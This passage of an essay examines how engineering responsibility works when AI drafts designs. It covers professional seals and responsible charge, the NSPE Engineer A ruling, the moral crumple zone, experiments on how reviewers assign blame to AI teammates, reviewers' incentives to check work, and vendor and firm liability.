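A similar design for engineers might ask for a rough estimate of the bracket's stress before showing the calculated one. An engineer who typed 100 megapascals and then saw 10 would look for the mistake in the load. The estimate would take a minute or two and keep the engineer in practice, but nobody seems to have tested such a design on engineers.

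### Where the next reviewers come from

Engineers learn to review designs partly by doing simpler work first, such as writing basic code or doing the calculations for brackets. AI can now do much of that work, and firms are already hiring fewer junior engineers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* calls the result the "skill pipeline problem". Fewer people start the training, and those who do learn less from it, while the demand for experienced reviewers stays high.

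The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose an industry has 1,000 engineers who can review designs, and 40 retire each year. Sixty juniors start each year, and 40 of them qualify as reviewers after ten years. If firms cut the intake to 30, the number of reviewers does not change for ten years, because juniors already in training keep qualifying. After that, only 20 qualify each year while 40 retire. If firms notice in year 12, when 960 reviewers remain, and go back to hiring 60 juniors a year, the first of them will qualify in year 22, when only 760 reviewers will be left.

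This calculation assumes that the industry will still need as many reviewers. An advocate of replacement would say that AI will check its own work long before year 10, and the progress of the past two years makes that plausible for software. The argument is weaker for bridges, where the hardest things to check are those nobody wrote down. AI might also train reviewers faster than ten years of junior work did, if juniors use it to ask questions and not just to get answers. It could show a junior engineer a hundred failed brackets in a week, which is more than most engineers see in a career.

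Firms have little reason to train engineers, because an engineer they train for ten years can leave for a competitor that trained nobody. Each firm saves money by hiring experienced engineers instead of training them, so the industry as a whole runs out of them.

There is little research on how juniors now learn at work. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) notes that most studies look at productivity instead, and cites work by Feng, Yun and Wang on junior developers who swing between relying on AI too much and avoiding it. Feng, Yun and Wang found that company policy influenced how much control developers kept more than the developers' own preferences did.

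A firm could have its juniors do some of the work without AI. In the earlier example, a bracket took 100 hours without AI and 70 with it. If the firm designs one bracket in ten without AI, the average rises from 70 hours to 73, or about 4%. If it designs one in four that way, the average is 77.5 hours, about 11% more than 70.

The firm would also have to make sure that people did the work themselves. In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial, about 25% did, despite a stricter warning.

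## Who answers for a design made with AI

An engineer who is out of practice can still sign a drawing. In the United States, a licensed professional engineer directs most of the engineering that public safety depends on, such as bridge design, and stamps the final documents with a personal seal. The duty to direct the work and answer for it is called responsible charge. In *Responsible Charge*, the National Society of Professional Engineers defines it as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work, a definition taken from a model law written for the states.

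### What the seal certifies

An engineer who seals a design certifies both the design and how they arrived at it. Under the Alabama Administrative Code, the engineer confirms that they made the technical decisions and used professional judgment throughout, and accepts responsibility. Under Colorado's rules as of September 2024 (reproduced by Justia), the engineer answers for the whole document unless a written note beside the seal limits their responsibility to certain disciplines, such as structural or civil. North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT, 2026) teaches engineers that they need the authority to change or reject work while it is in progress.

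Suppose an engineer receives a finished drawing of a bracket from a drafter they have never met, checks every number, finds nothing wrong and seals it. Even if the bracket is perfect, the engineer was not in responsible charge by NSPE's definition, because reviewing drawings afterwards without any part in the design does not count.

The same applies if the drafter is an AI system. An engineer in responsible charge takes part from conception to completion, so if a system designs the bracket alone and passes it on for signature, nobody is in responsible charge. The stent agent is a harder case. People made engineering decisions when they chose its goal, limits and simulation set-up, but nobody intervened during the 30 hours it worked. Whether that amounts to "direct control" depends on whether the agent is seen as a calculation the engineer started or as a colleague working unsupervised.

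Engineering bodies have mostly applied engineers' existing duty to the new tools. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) holds that the civil engineer must keep responsibility for a project and that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment. This position could become outdated as a claim about what AI can do, but as a rule about who answers for a bridge, it doesn't depend on how good the AI is.

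The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer who uses AI to exercise direct control, oversee all data inputs and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

The guideline is reasonable for a stress calculation, which an engineer can check by hand or with ordinary software. It is much harder to apply to a search, because an engineer without AI probably could not have found the stent agent's shape, which performed better than an industrial optimiser's. Taken literally, the guideline would rule out the designs to which AI contributes most. A more workable reading is that the engineer must be able to reproduce the evidence that the design is sound, however the AI found it.

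### The case of Engineer A

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, NSPE's ethics board ruled on the case of an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", who had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A used AI for both jobs, including a newly released drafting tool that Engineer A had never used.

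Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features required by local regulations. The board held that Engineer A could ethically use AI to draft the plans but acted unethically by sealing them without maintaining responsible charge. It said AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

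Engineer A had checked the report well, but it was only partly ethical because Engineer A had put the client's private information into an open AI interface without permission and had left out technical citations.

The ruling is less clear on disclosure. In its discussion, the board treats AI's contribution as large enough to warrant telling the client, but it concludes that Engineer A had no duty to do so unless the contract required it. It only recommends that engineers consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. A client who doesn't know that AI drew the plans has less reason to look for the kinds of mistakes AI makes.

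The board compared AI to an engineering intern. An engineer sets the intern's constraints, questions the intern's recommendations and accepts the work only after understanding it. For a bracket, the engineer sets the loads and the space for the bolts before the AI starts, then asks why it chose a casting over welded plate. This approach follows the augmentation framing and takes hours.

### Software has no seal

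Most software engineers hold no licence, so a developer who approves an AI agent's code doesn't put a professional seal on it and can't lose a licence over it. Approving code, which one Microsoft developer refused to delegate, can matter a great deal inside a company, but it isn't a legal duty to the public. The company answers to its customers, largely through contracts.

This leaves software companies free to decide how much of the work a person must direct. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the software engineer's role as moving from author to "editor-of-record", who directs and verifies what agents produce and remains ethically and legally accountable for it. An editor who sees only the finished work is doing something close to what NSPE says a licensed engineer may not do. A company could therefore use an agent, with a person reviewing its output only at the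 end, to produce a payroll program but not the drawings for a footbridge.

The line between the two is not always clear, because software also controls brakes and water pumps. NSPE wants people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct effect on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would extend licensing to the people who build the AI, but it wouldn't give them control over the designs made with it. A licensed engineer at an AI company might answer for how the company trained and tested a tool that sizes trusses, but can't supervise each footbridge that customers design with it.

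### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine if that person could predict and control its behaviour. If a lathe injures someone because the operator ignored the manual, the operator is to blame, and if the manual was wrong, the manufacturer is. But a machine that learns behaves in ways that its programmers did not specify and its operator cannot foresee. If it hurts someone and neither had enough control, blaming either seems unfair. Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and thought society would have to either accept it or stop using such machines.

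The responsibility gap is narrower than it sounds when an engineer can check the design before anyone builds it. Nobody may know why the sizer chose a thin section for the top chord of a truss, but an engineer who understands the bridge can still calculate the chord's buckling load. The gap widens again when a design is too large, or the deadline too short, for anyone to check it.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described nearly the opposite problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to a complex system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over it, and this protects the system. One of Elish's cases is the crash of Air France Flight 447, for which the pilots took much of the blame.

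Suppose an engineering firm has an AI system produce 40 drawings for a small bridge and gives a licensed engineer two hours to review them, or three minutes each. The engineer signs them all. Suppose also that one drawing in twenty has a serious fault. A three-minute review finds 20% of the faults, while a proper check takes 45 minutes per drawing and finds 90%. The engineer's time costs $100 an hour.

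| | Three minutes each | 45 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for 40 drawings | 2 hours | 30 hours |
| Cost of review | $200 | $3,000 |
| Faulty drawings sealed, on average | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of sealing at least one | 80% | 18% |

If the bridge fails, the engineer's seal will be on the faulty drawing. The manager who allowed two hours for the review and the vendor whose system made the mistake may not be named on it. The engineer takes blame for their decisions but is also at fault. An engineer in responsible charge could have checked two of the 40 drawings properly in 90 minutes and sent back the other 38. Colorado's rule lets an engineer limit a seal to structural work, but not to whatever the engineer noticed in a three-minute review.

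The same firm can have the gap before an accident and the crumple zone after it. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI, describes workplaces where informal habits decide who is accountable for AI output, so nobody can identify an owner when something goes wrong. In human resources, *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) finds that without clear sources, escalation procedures and accountability, responsibility for accuracy falls on the employee rather than the organisation that deployed the AI.

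Experiments suggest that people readily blame the human when a team of a human and an AI makes a mistake. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,800 participants. They read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as rejecting qualified applicants from a protected group. One member was a person, and the other was either an AI or another person. Nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake.

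On a 100-point scale, participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. In one experiment the human scored 66 with an AI teammate and 51 with a human one. The effect held even when participants imagined being the human, although people usually prefer to blame somebody else. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less free to act on its own, and that this perception explained the shift in blame.

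The studies used imagined mistakes at a bank and were not preregistered, so they are weak evidence of how a court or licensing board would treat an engineer. But if the explanation is right, the effect may shrink as people come to see AI agents as more independent.

### When a company calls its AI an employee

Companies can encourage people to see agents that way. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that 31% said their company already described AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said it listed AI agents on its organisation charts.

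The researchers then ran an experiment, which they had preregistered as *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026). Managers had 20 minutes to review five documents, such as job descriptions or budgets, in which the researchers had planted errors. All the managers in each field saw the same documents, but the researchers told one group that an AI tool had written them, another that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee called Alex had. The experiment produced 813 usable responses.

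On average, the label made no significant difference. But HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that, among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their organisation charts, those reviewing ALEX-3's work found about 16% fewer errors than those reviewing the AI tool's. The managers reviewing ALEX-3's work were also more likely to ask someone else to check it, and they shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. One manager told the researchers that when an agent called Kevin made errors, colleagues asked why Kevin had made a mistake.

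BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises an earlier article on the study and gives somewhat different figures: 18% fewer errors found, 9 percentage points less accountability for individuals and 8 points more for the AI. It presents these as results for managers in general, but Krass reports no significant difference overall, so the figures probably describe the same subgroup.

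That subgroup is small. If 23% of the 813 responses came from companies with AI on their charts, there were about 187, or roughly 62 in each of the three groups. Comparing two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The researchers balanced the groups by field, how often managers reviewed others' work and how often they used AI, but the public part of the registration does not mention organisation charts. Unless they planned that comparison in advance, the effect could be a chance finding among several subgroups they might have examined.

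The finding is still plausible, because a label should matter most where people believe it. Wiles compares the label to giving a spreadsheet a name. People blame themselves for a mistake they make in a spreadsheet, but if it were called Steve, they might eventually come to think "Steve made a mistake". An engineer whose firm lists "Truss Designer 2" as a member of the bridge team might see its drawings as a colleague's work and responsibility. Nobody has tested this on engineers, whose seals might make them more careful than managers reviewing a job description.

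The bank experiments made a different comparison from this one, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human teammate and found that people took on more responsibility when working with the AI. Wiles and colleagues compared an AI employee with an AI tool and found, in the subgroup, that people took on less when working with the AI employee. Both results fit a ranking in which people feel most responsible when they use a tool, less when they work with an AI colleague and least when they share the work with another person.

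This complicates the ethics board's advice to treat AI like an intern. In the experiment, managers reviewed documents most carefully when they thought a person had written them, so the comparison may help an engineer who questions interns' work, but one who assumes the firm hired a competent intern may check less.

Kropp, Bedard, Wiles and colleagues also found that presenting AI as an employee didn't meaningfully raise people's intention to adopt it. A firm that uses the label to win over its staff may get less careful review without making them meaningfully more willing to adopt AI.

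### A named engineer with time and authority

Wiles recommends that each agent have a human owner who takes responsibility for what it does. Licensed engineering already formally works this way, but the example of the engineer with 40 drawings shows that the responsible person also needs the 30 hours it takes to check them. If the AI produces 40 drawings a day, the firm needs about four engineers to check them, which uses up much of what it saved by automating the drafting.

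An engineer who answers for a design needs authority as much as time. In its advice to the US government on AI risk, NSPE asked for a responsible person who can approve or reject the process and methods of an AI project, as well as its results. In the bridge example, an engineer with that authority could refuse to use the drafting system until the vendor fixed a recurring fault, instead of correcting the same fault on every drawing.

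Even an engineer with enough time may choose not to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models workers who weigh the effort of checking against their own losses from a missed mistake, and finds that tiny differences in checking ability can produce sharply different behaviour. Suppose, as an invented example, that a check takes 45 minutes, one drawing in twenty contains a fault, and the engineer's own loss from missing it is equivalent to 18 hours of effort. A perfect check would save 18/20 = 0.9 hours per drawing on average, so a 0.75-hour check is worthwhile only for an engineer who catches more than 83% of faults. An engineer who catches 85% would check every drawing, while one who catches 80% would check none.

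If the AI improves so that only one drawing in 25 is faulty, a perfect check saves only 0.72 hours, which is too little for engineers to bother checking. An engineer who catches 85% of faulty drawings would have sealed 0.3 of them in every 40 drawings with the worse AI, but seals 1.6 with the better one because she no longer checks. The better software therefore makes the bridge less safe, even though nobody was lazy or biased.

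A missed fault harms the firm far more than it harms the engineer. If the firm loses 200 hours to a missed fault, checking is worthwhile for the firm even when the reviewer catches only one fault in ten. The firm could bring the engineer's incentives closer to its own by setting aside hours for checking as part of the job and rewarding engineers for the faults they find. Harsher punishment for missed faults would also encourage checking, but it would push the engineer further into the crumple zone.

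*HAIF* points out that checking also takes the skills of a firm's best engineers. These are usually the people whose workload the firm bought the AI to reduce, and they may be out of practice.

### Liability for the firm or the vendor

A firm that has to pay for its mistakes has a reason to give reviewers enough time. In the 40-drawing example, a proper review costs $2,800 more than a quick one and prevents 1.4 faulty drawings on average. If each faulty drawing costs more than $2,000, a firm that bears that cost will pay for the proper review. A firm that can leave the cost with the engineer, or with whoever uses the bridge, saves $2,800 by choosing the quick one.

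Holding the firm liable works only if it has enough money or insurance to cover the loss, and if someone can trace the loss to the design. If a bracket fails after ten years, the firm that designed it may no longer exist.

Courts also need a standard for judging the firm. An engineer's standard of care is roughly the skill and care that a competent engineer would use in the same situation. How much checking of AI output that involves is still unsettled. The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) has published guidelines on AI for design firms but states that they don't establish any part of the standard of care. According to HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research* (2026), the council holds that engineers remain responsible for the quality of the work whether or not they use AI.

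Making the vendor liable would put the cost on the only party that can fix the AI. If the vendor cut the share of faulty drawings from one in twenty to one in a hundred, the engineer with two hours for checking would seal 0.32 faulty drawings on average, almost as few as with 30 hours of checking at the old error rate. Every customer would benefit from the lower error rate.

But many faults start with the customer. If an engineer enters a pump's mass in a field for newtons, or leaves out the water in a pipe, the vendor can fairly say that its software worked correctly with the input it received. A vendor can also avoid liability by writing into the contract that a licensed engineer must check every drawing. That puts the engineer with two hours back in the crumple zone. Sometimes there is no vendor to sue, as when Engineer A used open-source software.

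### Oversight required by law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems, so a firm buying one has to check which duties currently apply. An AI system that helps run a water network can count as high-risk, but software that helps an engineer draw the network's pipes probably does not, because it is used before the network starts running. For most design work, licensing rules therefore matter more than the Act.

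Inspectors also have to be able to check whether a legal duty of oversight was met. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording how much control a person hands to the AI, how they oversee it afterwards and whether they take control back. For the 40 drawings, the record would show three minutes on each, no changes and no drawings sent back. An investigator could then see that the review was a formality, and the firm's timesheet would show who was responsible for that. But an engineer who knows about the record could leave each drawing open for 45 minutes while doing something else.

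NSPE has asked US agencies for independent checks of AI systems, with a professional engineer in responsible charge of the checks. An outside engineer has no deadline to meet on the bridge and so has less reason to hurry. But that engineer would test the drafting system in general, and a system that passes can still get an unusual bridge wrong.

### Matching the remedy to the aim

Holding a named engineer responsible for a design suits AI that assists engineers. Engineers who set the loads, choose the concept and question the calculation know the design before they seal it, and they have made the decisions they are certifying. They need less time for the final check because they did much of the checking along the way.

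The same remedy works poorly for AI that replaces engineers. If no engineer took part in the design, naming one at the end creates a moral crumple zone and doesn't meet NSPE's definition of responsible charge. A company that sells a "virtual engineer" can better answer for its designs than a person who sees them for three minutes. Holding the vendor and the firm liable, with independent testing, is therefore more honest when AI replaces engineers. For work that needs a seal, states would also have to change their licensing laws.

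Vendor liability could help a town that can't afford an engineer to inspect its footbridge and can't judge an AI's assessment itself. Suppose a collapse would cost $5 million and the vendor offers to pay if its inspection misses the cause. If the vendor thinks the chance of having to pay is one in 10,000, the promise costs it about $500 on average, and it can offer the inspection cheaply. If it thinks the chance is one in 100, the promise costs about $50,000. If the vendor asks a very high price or refuses to make the promise, the town learns something about how far the vendor trusts its own software.
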